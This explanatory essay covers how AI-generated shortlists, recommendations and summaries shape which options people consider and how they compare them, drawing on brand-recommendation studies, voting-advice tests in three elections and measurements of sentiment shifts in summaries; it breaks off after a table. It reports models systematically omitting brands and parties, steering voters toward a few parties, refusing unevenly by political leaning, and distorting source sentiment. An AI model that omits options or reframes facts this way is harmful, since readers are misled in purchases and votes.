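# How AI-Generated Text Shapes Which Options Decision-Makers See and Compare

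## From a request to a decision: the basic ideas

People now make many ordinary decisions after reading text written by a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to a request. Assistants or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are products built on language models. The text may be a shortlist, a summary, a comparison or a recommendation. It can affect a decision because it helps determine which options the reader sees and how those options look next to each other.

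A manager at a forty-person firm has to replace its payroll software. The manager asks an AI assistant which product to buy and gets back three names, A, B and C, each with a short description. The manager reads the descriptions, checks the prices and buys B.

Suppose a hundred payroll products were on sale to that firm. These are the available options, meaning everything the manager could have bought, whether or not the manager knew about it. A, B and C are the generated set, the options that the model's text names in reply to one request. The term comes from *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The consideration set is what the manager weighs before choosing. Here it matches the generated set, but the two can differ. If the firm's accountant had praised a fourth product, D, the manager might have weighed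 four. If the manager had remembered bad telephone support from C, only A and B would have remained. The manager's final choice is B.

D could be the best product for this firm, but the manager never compared it with B. This is a different kind of failure from a comparison that goes wrong, and it is harder for the manager to notice.

The manager in this case also makes the decision. The assistant is an advice-only system, which means it informs or recommends, and a person makes the choice and carries it out. If the manager had told an AI agent to pick a product and sign up for it, that would have been delegation.

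### How a model arrives at three names

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well how a passage continues. The model produces an answer about payroll software in the same way, as a continuation built one word or part of a word at a time. It therefore readily produces names that appear often in the training text and does poorly with rare ones. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) draws this pattern from earlier research on what models recall. Developers then tune the model on human judgements of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that look complete and even-handed, which favours listing several plausible products over naming one.

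Many assistants also search the web when they receive a request and write the answer from the pages they find. The list then reflects the search engine's ranking, and the results can vary with the user's location and profile. A payroll product released after the training text ends will usually appear in the answer only if the search finds it or the manager's question mentions it.

The operator, the company that runs the assistant, can add instructions that the user normally doesn't see. For example, an assistant on a payroll vendor's website might be instructed to discuss only that vendor's products, and one inside an accounting package might be limited to products that connect to the package. Users may not be able to tell from the answer that it was restricted, because it can read like a survey of the whole market.

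Chance also affects which options appear. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software usually draws one of them at random, so the same question can bring up C on Monday and D on Tuesday. Developers can turn the randomness down, but Żatuchin cites studies in which identical requests still got different answers at low settings. An early draw also affects later ones, because the model continues from the names already in the answer.

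It is usually hard to say which of these caused a particular omission. Żatuchin put 250 questions to three AI systems, five times each in February 2026 and again in September, and counted the brands in the answers. Żatuchin suggests that training text, retrieval and tuning explain the pattern, but did not measure them separately. The user's wording also matters. Malthouse and colleagues found that describing a buyer's needs changed which brands came up, so a manager who mentions forty employees and hourly pay may get a different set of three.

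### Bounded rationality and choice architecture

A list of three products would matter little to a buyer who was going to examine all hundred anyway. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in the 1950s that real people can't decide that way, because they have limited time and incomplete information and can't work through every consequence of every alternative. He called this bounded rationality. People with these limits often search until they find something that looks good enough, then stop. The payroll manager, with one free afternoon and three respectable products on the screen, has good reason to stop there.

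If people examine only some of the available options, the way those options are presented matters. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, called this presentation choice architecture in their book *Nudge* (2008). It includes the number of options, their order, their wording and any defaults. Their best-known example is a school cafeteria, which has to arrange its food in some way, and the arrangement affects what the children take.

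A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A chatbot's answer seldom contains one, because a manager who ignores the answer buys nothing. An assistant does set a default when it drafts an order form with the annual plan already ticked. A sentence such as "for most small firms, B is the safe pick" is a recommendation, though a tired reader may treat it much like a default.

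A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. For example, one answer might say that 97 in 100 of product B's payroll runs need no correction, and another that 3 in 100 need one. Both answers give the same facts, so if more managers buy B after reading the first, that is a framing effect. A difference in wording that doesn't change how many managers buy B is not a framing effect.

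Salience is how strongly an option or an attribute draws attention relative to the others. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) takes its version from work by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which buyers give extra weight to whatever stands out against the rest of the set. If A costs $6 per employee per month, B costs $7 and C costs $19, price stands out. If a $7 product that cannot file taxes replaces C, tax filing stands out instead, although A and B haven't changed. Because salience depends on the whole set, even a decoy, an option that is plainly worse than one of the others, may shift the choice among the rest.

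Together, the wording, order, emphasis and comparison of the options in a text make up their presentation.

Shops and search engines were choice architectures long before chatbots, but Malthouse and colleagues point to a difference in where the options come from. A retailer stocks a shelf from a known catalogue, and a search engine ranks pages that already exist. A model working without search can list brands without using a catalogue or having an employee pick the entries. They call such models "emergent choice architects". The term fits less well when an operator's instructions limit the list to certain products, because someone has then designed the arrangement.

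### The two-stage formula

Since the late 1960s, marketing researchers have described buying as a two-stage process in which people first narrow down the options, then choose from what is left. *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) gives the example of a traveller on a booking site who filters by rating, price and number of stars, reducing five hundred hotels to three. People tend to compare only a few options. A 1990 study cited in the paper found that they considered an average of 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinners. An assistant's list of three payroll products is about as long as the one a shopper would have considered unaided, which may be partly why it feels sufficient.

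The two stages combine in one formula:

P(x) = Σ P(S) × P(x | S, presentation)

P(x) is the probability that the person chooses option x. The sum runs over every possible consideration set S. P(S) is the probability that the person considers exactly the options in S, and the last term is the probability that they choose x from that set, given how the text presents the options. The formula only splits the probability of a choice into parts and holds for any choice, so the empirical work is to estimate those parts.

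Suppose many managers in the same position ask the same question, and each considers exactly the three products in the answer they get. Product D appears in 40 percent of the answers, in two different combinations.

| Products in the answer | Share of answers | Managers who choose D from this set | Contribution to D's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| A, B, D | 25% | 44% | 11% |
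| A, C, D | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| All answers | 100% | | 20% |

D wins 20 percent of all choices, which is half of the 40 percent of cases in which it appears. Suppose D's maker improves its presentation as much as possible, so that the description is perfect, D is listed first, and every manager who sees it buys it. The two middle figures in the third column then rise to 100 percent, and D's total rises to 25 plus 15, or 40 percent. However well D is presented, its total can't exceed the share of sets that include it, because nobody can choose D from a set that omits it.

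The share of answers that include D, by contrast, can rise to 100 percent. If D appeared in 80 percent of answers and still won half the time, it would reach the same 40 percent with no better description than before. If it appeared in all of them, it would reach 50 percent. Presentation still matters, because answers could include D every time and describe it so badly that nobody buys it.

The ceiling is an average over many answers, but each manager reads only one. If that answer lists only A, B and C, D has no chance of being chosen, however well other answers describe it.

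The 40 percent ceiling also depends on managers considering only what they read. If a quarter of those who don't see D in the answer remember it or hear of it from colleagues, and weigh it anyway, D enters another 15 percent of consideration sets (a quarter of the remaining 60), which raises the ceiling to 55 percent. So omission should reduce D's chances most when readers know little about the market, which is probably also when they are most inclined to ask an assistant.

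A product that wins only half the time it appears may be losing to a better product rather than suffering from poor presentation. *Assortment and Price Optimization Under the Two-Stage Luce model* (2017) summarises a model by the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which a buyer considers each option with some probability and then takes the best of those considered. Suppose the buyer considers D, the second-best product, 40 percent of the time and, independently, considers the best product half the time. The buyer chooses D only when considering it without the best product, which happens 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of the time. This is the same total as in the table, even though wording has no effect in this example. To show that presentation matters, a researcher has to keep the set of options fixed and change only the presentation.

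Akchen and Mitrofanov tested how much of choice the first stage explains with an extreme model, in which people form a consideration set and then pick from it at random, with each member equally likely. (In the payroll example, D would get a third of 40 percent, or about 13 percent.) Random picking is unrealistic, but on grocery sales data the model predicted purchases about as well as much more elaborate ones. They also cite a 1978 study by the marketing scholar John Hauser, in which a model with consideration sets explained up to 78 percent of the variation in customers' choices. These results are good evidence that the narrowing stage matters a great deal, but they come from shoppers who did their own narrowing, mostly among familiar brands. The share of choice that narrowing explains could well be different when software draws up the list.

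The formula also helps sort the evidence on AI, since a finding about one term does not carry over to the other. Researchers who ask models questions and count the names in the answers learn how often each generated set occurs. This is evidence about P(S) only to the extent that readers consider the options they are shown. Żatuchin states that a brand's rate of inclusion in answers is not evidence of any buyer's awareness, consideration or choice. Estimating the second term requires an experiment in which participants see the same options in different presentations and then choose.

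### How common such decisions are

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Forty-two percent use them to search for information, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so a fair number see AI-written text without going to a chatbot for it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people worldwide use ChatGPT and that seeking information and clarification is still the largest category of use outside work.

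McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist* comes closer to measuring how many people use AI to choose between products, rather than just to look things up. It draws on a February 2026 survey of 4,008 American consumers, 68 percent of whom had used an AI tool in the past three months. Of those users, 19 percent had used one to discover or decide on brands, products or services, which is roughly one in eight of all consumers surveyed.

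Many managers use AI, but not for much of the week. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of them use AI in a typical week, for about an hour and a half on average.

For business software, the payroll manager's own market, surveys differ on how many buyers start their research with a chatbot. G2's *The Answer Economy* reports that 71 percent of more than 1,000 software buyers rely on chatbots somewhere in their research, and that 51 percent start with a chatbot more often than with Google. G2 runs a software review site and tells vendors in the same report that reviews shape chatbots' answers, so it stands to gain from high figures. A January 2026 survey of 556 buyers by the company Software Finder, reported by MarketingProfs,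 found that 20 percent turn to AI tools first and 48 percent to Google. The two surveys used different questions and samples, which could explain much of the gap. Their results are closer on whether buyers use AI at any stage, since 55 percent of Software Finder's respondents use it to compare products.

G2 also asked whether a chatbot had influenced the buyer's most recent choice of vendor. A third of respondents said they had chosen a vendor they hadn't considered before. These answers are self-reported, with no comparison group, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them. If the answers are even roughly right, though, generated sets quite often introduce buyers to unfamiliar products, as well as leaving others out.

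## Which options the text names and which it leaves out

An omission is an available option that does not appear in the generated set. If a manager asks an assistant for payroll products and it names three out of a hundred, it omits ninety-seven. Most of those omissions do no harm, because many of the products would suit the firm badly and the manager would not read a hundred descriptions. An omission matters when the reader would have had good reason to consider the missing option. It matters more when it recurs, because asking again doesn't bring up the missing option.

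To find omissions, a researcher has to compare the answers with a list of the available options from another source, such as market data or a ballot paper, because the answers alone don't show what is missing.

Product D might be missing from the payroll manager's list for any of four reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Why D is missing | Payroll example | What could bring D back |
|---|---|---|
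| D is rare in the training text | D's maker is small and few people have written about it | Web search, or a request that mentions D's unusual features |
| The assistant can't retrieve pages about D | The sites that review D block AI crawlers | Access to those pages |
| The request excludes D | The manager asks for "the top three" products | Different wording, or a longer list |
| The operator excludes D | The assistant runs on a rival vendor's website | The same question put to another assistant |

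Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages for search engines and AI companies. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask them not to fetch the site's pages.

The causes can combine, since a small vendor that few people write about will probably also rank low in searches. A single answer can also omit D by chance, so researchers repeat a question many times before they treat an omission as systematic.

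### Brands that never appear

Malthouse and colleagues applied this method to cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They took the main competing brands in each category from market data and added a few that had come up in trial runs. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands, 40 times per model and category, which produced 1,200 lists. They switched off web search and sent the requests straight to the models rather than through a chat product. Blocked pages therefore can't explain why brands were missing, and an operator's instructions probably can't either, which leaves the models' training and the request as possible explanations.

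They used two measures. Brand Recommendation Probability is the share of lists in which a brand appears. Mean Reciprocal Rank also accounts for position. A brand scores 1 in a list where it comes first, 1/2 where it comes second, 1/3 where it comes third, and 0 where it is absent, and the measure averages these scores.

A vendor that tracks only a product's Mean Reciprocal Rank can't tell how often lists omit it. Suppose product D comes first in half of all lists and is absent from the rest, while product E comes second in every list. Both have a Mean Reciprocal Rank of 0.5, but D can lose up to half of all choices because of omission, while E loses none.

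Six models from three companies named the same five cordless drill brands in every list: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Each list held at most five names, so these brands left no room for others. The order varied, but DeWalt was usually first. Craftsman and Black+Decker, both established power tool brands, never appeared. L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI were also missing from every hiking jacket list, and Braun and Philips from every coffee maker list.

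Popularity explains only some of this. Disney Cruise Line scores well above Viking on the research firm Kantar's measure of brand salience, yet the models recommended Viking prominently and Disney almost never. For drills and jackets, they tended to recommend expensive brands. The best predictor of a brand's prominence was how often people search for it on Google, followed by how much they discuss it online. Advertising spending added almost no predictive power once the researchers accounted for both. These are correlations, and a brand that people already want would attract searches, discussion and recommendations.

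Malthouse and colleagues then changed the request to try to bring back two of the missing brands. They first described a shopper's needs without naming a brand. One request came from a teacher who wanted a waterproof jacket for school field trips, "tough, affordable, and available in normal sizes". Next, they used language from the brands' marketing.

| What the request contained | Lists naming Craftsman | Lists naming L.L.Bean |
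|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| A shopper's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| The brand's own marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

So the models had learned about both brands, but ordinary requests hadn't brought them up. This doesn't help the teacher much, because a shopper who can reproduce L.L.Bean's marketing language already knows about L.L.Bean and doesn't need an assistant to suggest it. The researchers picked these two brands because they had been absent, so the figures don't show how often a description of needs would make a missing brand appear in general. Because no shoppers took part, the figures also can't show whether anyone would have bought the jacket.

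### Voting advice in three elections

Elections suit this kind of test because the complete list of options is public. Voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match a user's opinions with the positions of every party, also provide an established alternative to compare with. Nearly seven million people used the Dutch one, StemWijzer, in the week before the 2017 election, according to Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026).

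Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and a similar tool, Kieskompas (*AP warns*, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok for the three parties that best matched each of 1,500 invented voters, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). In over 56 percent of cases, the party in first place was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the green left and Labour. For one chatbot the figure was above 80 percent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for the alliance.

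The 56 percent figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the opinions the authority gave its invented voters. It is more telling that four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched the party's own views and the right answer was therefore known. However, the authority was counting first places, and each answer contained three parties, so a party that never came first might still have been named. In the terms used for brands, the test measures prominence more than inclusion.

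Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, examined which parties AI models recommend to voters and why. In the last week of the campaign for Japan's election of February 8, 2026, they gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search on. Each profile included a gender, a region, an urban or rural home, and either an opinion on one of twelve issues or no opinion. The model had to recommend one of eleven parties.

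Stating an opinion shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's gender or home moved them by at most 7. A voting adviser should respond more to opinions than to demographics, but nearly all the left-leaning profiles led the models to recommend the same party, the Japanese Communist Party. When a voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance of that recommendation rose by between 37 and 98 points, depending on the model. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on that issue, and a third left-of-centre party, Centrist Reform, was larger than the Communists, who hold about 0.9 percent of the seats in the lower house. The models did not favour the Communists in general. When the profile contained no opinion, four of the five models recommended the party less than 2 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini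 did so 7.3 percent of the time.

The design of the request partly explains this. A voter who states one opinion may fit several parties equally well, and a model allowed to name only one has to break the tie. All the models broke it the same way, as did four newer models that Miyazaki and Hall tested in March. Had each model broken it differently, or at random, the recommendations would have spread across the left. As it was, a thousand left-leaning voters asking separately would mostly have heard about the same one party.

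Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which sites AI companies could crawl. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on a website open to crawlers, while Japan's major news outlets restrict AI companies' access. The party's site was among the most cited in the answers. When the researchers asked models to classify web addresses as news or public relations, the models often classified *Akahata* as news, which is understandable because it looks like a newspaper.

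This explanation rests largely on citations, not all of which support it. It fits GPT-5 Mini, which relied mainly on party websites in 42 percent of its answers, better than the two versions of xAI's Grok. Those drew mostly on national newspapers, above all the business daily *Nikkei*, so the barriers evidently weren't keeping them out. If a shortage of independent news caused the convergence, Grok should have shown the least of it, but it showed the largest shifts towards the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall themselves say the citations don't explain the differences between models. The open newspaper probably contributed to the convergence, but the models may also have learned from their training text to associate these opinions with the Communists.

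GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party in 20 percent of cases. The rate was 16 percent for left-leaning opinions overall but 38 percent for right-leaning opinions about foreign workers. A refusal leaves out all eleven parties, and it is the closest thing in these studies to omission by an operator. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) cites a 2024 statement by OpenAI that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but the models tried in that paper usually did so anyway when pressed.

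Atkinson and Saproza's own study, from November 2026, is more favourable to AI advice. They took 6,022 real people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and had told a survey where they stood on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11. The respondents had also rated how much each issue mattered to them, from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should have chosen, judging by the issues and their importance. By their description, the files they uploaded also listed the party each person had voted for, so the actual votes could have influenced some of the recommendations. They then scored the fit between a voter and a party:

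fit = −Σ (importance of the issue × distance between the voter and the party on it)

A perfect match scores zero. A party two points away from the voter loses ten points on an issue of importance 5 but only two on an issue of importance 1. The party positions came from a survey of political experts, so the researchers could compare Gemini's choice with both the party the person had voted for and the best-fitting party on the list.

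Gemini picked a better-fitting party than the voter had chosen in just over half of cases, the same party in about a third, and a worse-fitting one in about one in eight. The average gain was 7.84 points, roughly equal to moving a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People with little education or little interest in politics gained the most, and conventional voting advice applications tend not to reach them.

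But Gemini's recommendations were still lopsided. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, whereas the formula would have recommended it to 19 percent and about 15 percent had voted for it. Die Linke, a left-wing party, was the best fit for 5 percent, but Gemini recommended it to fewer than 2 percent. The mistakes mostly stayed within a political bloc, so people who matched best with Die Linke were usually recommended the Social Democrats. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may simply appear more often in the training text than smaller parties do, though they didn't test this. The errors also vary between models. Earlier research that they cite found that ChatGPT 3.5 overestimated support for Die Linke when it predicted how Germans had voted in 2017.

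The German result is consistent with the Dutch and Japanese ones, because advice can improve the match for most voters and still hide a party from nearly everyone it suits. Which effect matters more depends on what the voter would otherwise have done. Someone who would have guessed is better off with Gemini, but someone who would have filled in a questionnaire covering every party may be worse off. The gain also looks larger than it would be in practice, because the score covers only three issues. If a person voted for Die Linke because of its housing policy, the formula counts a switch to the Social Democrats as an improvement whenever they are closer to that person on the three scored issues. Real users also don't give a chatbot their opinions as a table of numbers.

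These studies show what the models recommend, but none shows how anyone voted after reading a chatbot's advice. The researchers invented the Dutch and Japanese voters, and the Germans had already voted and never saw Gemini's recommendations. The effect on an election would also depend on how many people ask for advice. In the Netherlands, only a minority said they were likely to use AI for this, with survey figures from the University of Amsterdam (2025) showing 17.2 percent among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9 percent among those aged 55 and over.

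### How the problem is posed

A manager who asks which payroll software to buy has already excluded the option of paying an outside firm to run the payroll. A list of software will not include that option, however good the model. Formulating a problem therefore selects among options before any list is written, and it can remove a whole class of them at once, a little like what political scientists call agenda power.

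People also use assistants at this stage. The manager might type that payroll keeps going wrong and ask what to do. If the answer treats this as a software problem, every later list of options will contain software.

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a randomised trial that researchers at the business school INSEAD ran with 305 MBA students. Students who had a language model's help came up with more alternatives. But when the help began while they were still working out what the problem was, their alternatives had less strategic focus. Help that began later, when they were generating and evaluating ideas, did not reduce their focus.

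The design appears to be the one Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) registered in advance in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. Students read a short case about a company with falling profits, named the possible causes and then listed what the company could do. One group worked alone, another used a model for both steps, and a third used it only for the options. Under the registered plan, coders who didn't know each student's group would mark each option as strategic or operational, and would note whether it meant continuing the current strategy, expanding or leaving the business. "Less strategic focus" therefore probably means that more of the options were operational, such as cutting delivery costs, rather than strategic, such as closing a division.

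The researchers suggest that the model's account of the problem anchored students by giving them a starting point that limited where they looked next. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence because students were randomly assigned to each kind of help. But they were working on a class exercise, and managers who know their company well may be harder to anchor.

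Other work also suggests that models are less useful for posing a problem than for adding to a list. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) compared people who reframed a problem by hand with people who used a model in one of three ways, and found no evidence that the models helped. The most structured of these ways took about 28 minutes on average, five minutes longer than working by hand.

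Objectives are part of the formulation too, because they determine what counts as a good option. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* describes research on AI-written lists of objectives. Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of decision analysis based on people's values, judged two such lists "better than most individuals could create". But he said neither was fit for comparing options, because a comparison should include only fundamental objectives. In the payroll case, paying staff correctly is a fundamental objective, and automatic error alerts are one means to it. A comparison that scores both counts the same benefit twice, which makes a product with plenty of alerts look better than it is. The lists became shorter and better organised when the researchers had the model reason in steps and revise its work after expert criticism.

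Sometimes a person frames a choice too narrowly, and the model could widen it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied this with 307 moral dilemmas that each began with two options. They added a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side, and a reframed alternative, which changes the conflict itself, for instance by bringing in someone the original options ignored. Suppose a nurse sees a friend make a dangerous mistake and can either report it or keep quiet. As a compromise, the nurse could give the friend until tomorrow to report it first. A reframed alternative would be to ask the hospital to review the shifts that leave staff so tired.

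When all four options were on the page, people chose one of the two additions about 60 percent of the time, only somewhat more than the 50 percent expected from random choice. Most of the difference came from the compromise, which received 35 to 38 percent of choices, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Still, many people who would otherwise have had to pick one of the original two options preferred an added one once they saw it. This evidence from human choices shows why an omitted alternative can matter even when the reader is satisfied with the options given.

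Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives written by models with those of people who had or were pursuing graduate degrees. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 68 percent of the time and the human ones won 24 percent. On the feasibility of the reframed alternatives, GPT-5 and the human writers were nearly equal, at 44 and 43 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 59 percent. The evaluators judged only the text, and nobody tried the alternatives out.

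Models can find a third option, often a better one than an educated person writes. But Choi and colleagues explicitly asked for one and explained what kind they wanted. The nurse who asks "should I report my friend or not?" hasn't done that, and the study doesn't show how often a model would suggest a third option without being asked.

When fifteen models chose among the four options, they also picked the added alternatives 41 percent of the time if people had written them and 82 percent of the time if GPT-5 had. Authorship made almost no difference to human participants' choices. The human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. If the preference for model-written alternatives is real, a model that shortlists submitted proposals could favour the ones that another model wrote.

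### One person's list and everyone's lists

Some researchers argue that AI widens what people consider and others that it narrows it, but they are often measuring different things. For example, ten managers who each think of three payroll products on their own might name fifteen different products between them, because their experience differs. If all ten then ask an assistant and consider the same five products it names, each manager considers five products instead of three, but the group as a whole considers five instead of fifteen.

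The evidence that AI widens the range of options comes mainly from single lists. The INSEAD students produced more alternatives with AI help. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared how well people and GPT-4 found analogies for a business problem, such as a company in another industry that once faced the same difficulty. GPT-4 retrieved many more of the relevant analogies but also included poor ones. People found fewer but were better at judging which ones fitted. The paper recommends having the model generate candidates and a person filter them. This helps only if the person checks the candidates, which is harder with a long list.

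The evidence that AI narrows the range of options comes from comparing many people's lists or many models' answers. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on brainstorming that found little variety among the ideas people produced with ChatGPT. This may be partly because users often typed similar requests. The researchers note that even small changes in wording can lead to more varied results.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that using a variety of models does not solve the problem. The study asked 25 models a set of open-ended questions, collected 50 answers per question from each model, and then looked at groups of the 50 most similar answers. If each model had its own way of answering, all 50 answers in a group would come from a single model. On average they came from about eight models, and for some questions from more than ten. Different models often gave nearly the same answer,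 sometimes word for word.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this work in September 2026 and found the evidence weaker than it had looked, though they leave open whether the hivemind is real. The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers supposedly fell into two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in several ways, including labelling what each answer compared time to, and none of the checks supported the claim. They also objected that the original study had used answers to unrelated questions as the baseline for judging how similar answers to the same question were. Any two replies about payroll software will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. This difference in topic accounted for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it. They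 also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, contrary to the original conclusion that only changes in training would help.

Lists of brands avoid part of this dispute because two names either match or don't, so nobody has to judge how similar they are, as they would with two metaphors. For some products, the lists are very similar across models. In the study by Malthouse and colleagues, the same five drill brands filled the lists of all six models, and five cat food brands did the same in their category. The study didn't ask people the same question, so it has no human baseline. If 240 shoppers each had to name five drill brands from memory, they might well name DeWalt and Makita most of the time too, though they probably wouldn't all leave out Craftsman.

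Business strategy may be another case. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* summarises a study by Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina. The researchers gave seven models seven basic strategic choices, each between two alternatives, and varied the kind of company. The models' answers tended to follow fashionable ideas rather than the company's circumstances, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop".

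How much harm such sameness does depends on the decision. A payroll manager loses nothing if ten thousand other firms buy the same good product. A company that adopts the same strategy as its rivals may lose most of the benefit, since a strategy often works because competitors aren't following it. A team whose members all brainstorm with one assistant loses the variety that was the reason for asking several people. In a market or an election, sameness mostly harms the companies or parties left out, such as Craftsman or the CDA, and the minority of people they would have suited best.

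Agreement between models can also mislead careful people. A shopper who compares lists of drills from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude may well see the same five brands on all three. The lists look like three independent opinions, so the shopper has little reason to look for a sixth brand.

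## How wording changes a choice between the same options

Two managers can consider the same three payroll products and buy different ones because their AI assistants described the products differently. In the two-stage formula, this difference in wording affects the second term, the choice from a given set.

### Same facts, selected facts and wrong facts

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example of a framing effect. They asked students to imagine that a disease threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

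| Wording | The certain programme | The gamble | Share choosing the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance that nobody does | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. Yet support for the programme with the certain outcome differed by 50 percentage points between the groups. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when considering gains and accept it when considering losses. Saving 200 people looks like a gain compared with everyone dying, while 400 deaths look like a loss compared with everyone living.

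In equivalence framing, two texts give the same facts in different words, so a reader could work out either text from the other. Emphasis framing makes different true facts prominent. An error is a false statement. All three can change a choice, and people often call them all "framing" or "bias", which makes the research harder to compare.

Suppose a customer reviews payroll product B after a year. Eleven of the twelve monthly payroll runs needed no correction. Support took two days to fix the other one. The price rose from $6 to $7 per employee, and the customer would buy B again. An assistant could summarise the review in three ways.

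| Summary | What changed |
|---|---|
| One run in twelve needed a correction, which took two days. The price rose from $6 to $7. The customer would buy B again. | Equivalence framing: eleven successes became one failure |
| Eleven runs in twelve needed no correction, and the customer would buy B again. | Emphasis framing: the delay and the price rise are gone |
| All twelve runs went through without a correction, and the customer would buy B again. | Plain error |

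Other summaries are harder to classify. "B is reliable" might be a fair description of eleven good runs in twelve, or a false one, since a bad run means forty people get paid late. An omission can also amount to an error. If the customer had ended the review by cancelling the contract, a summary that mentioned only the eleven good runs would contain nothing false, but most readers would misunderstand what the customer thought.

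Even in the disease problem, the two descriptions may not be equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel found in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between equivalent phrases also conveys information. A colleague who mentions that one payroll run in twelve failed probably expected fewer failures. A manager who draws the same conclusion from an AI assistant's wording may be mistaken, because the wording could come from a random draw.

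Fact-checking a summary can catch an error, but finding a one-sided selection also requires comparing the summary with its source. Equivalence framing passes both checks, so researchers can detect it only by comparing the choices of people who read different versions.

### How often summaries change the sentiment of a text

A reader who sees only a summary can't tell how much it differs from its source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues at UC San Diego measured this difference for several models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), then tested whether it affects buying. They had the models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN.

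Their first measure concerns sentiment. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(label of the source ≠ label of the summary)

Here n is the number of summaries, and I equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. If 160 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their source, φ is 16 percent.

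The second measure concerns primacy, which here means giving too much weight to the beginning of the source. A review that opens with praise and ends in complaints would come out too favourable. The researchers cut each source into three equal parts and used a standard technique to score how close in meaning the summary was to each part, with 1 as the highest score. They then counted the summaries that were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle:

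ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05)

A summary that scores 0.90 against the beginning and 0.84 against the middle counts as biased. One that scores 0.90 and 0.86 doesn't.

| Model | Sentiment changed, reviews | Sentiment changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
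| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
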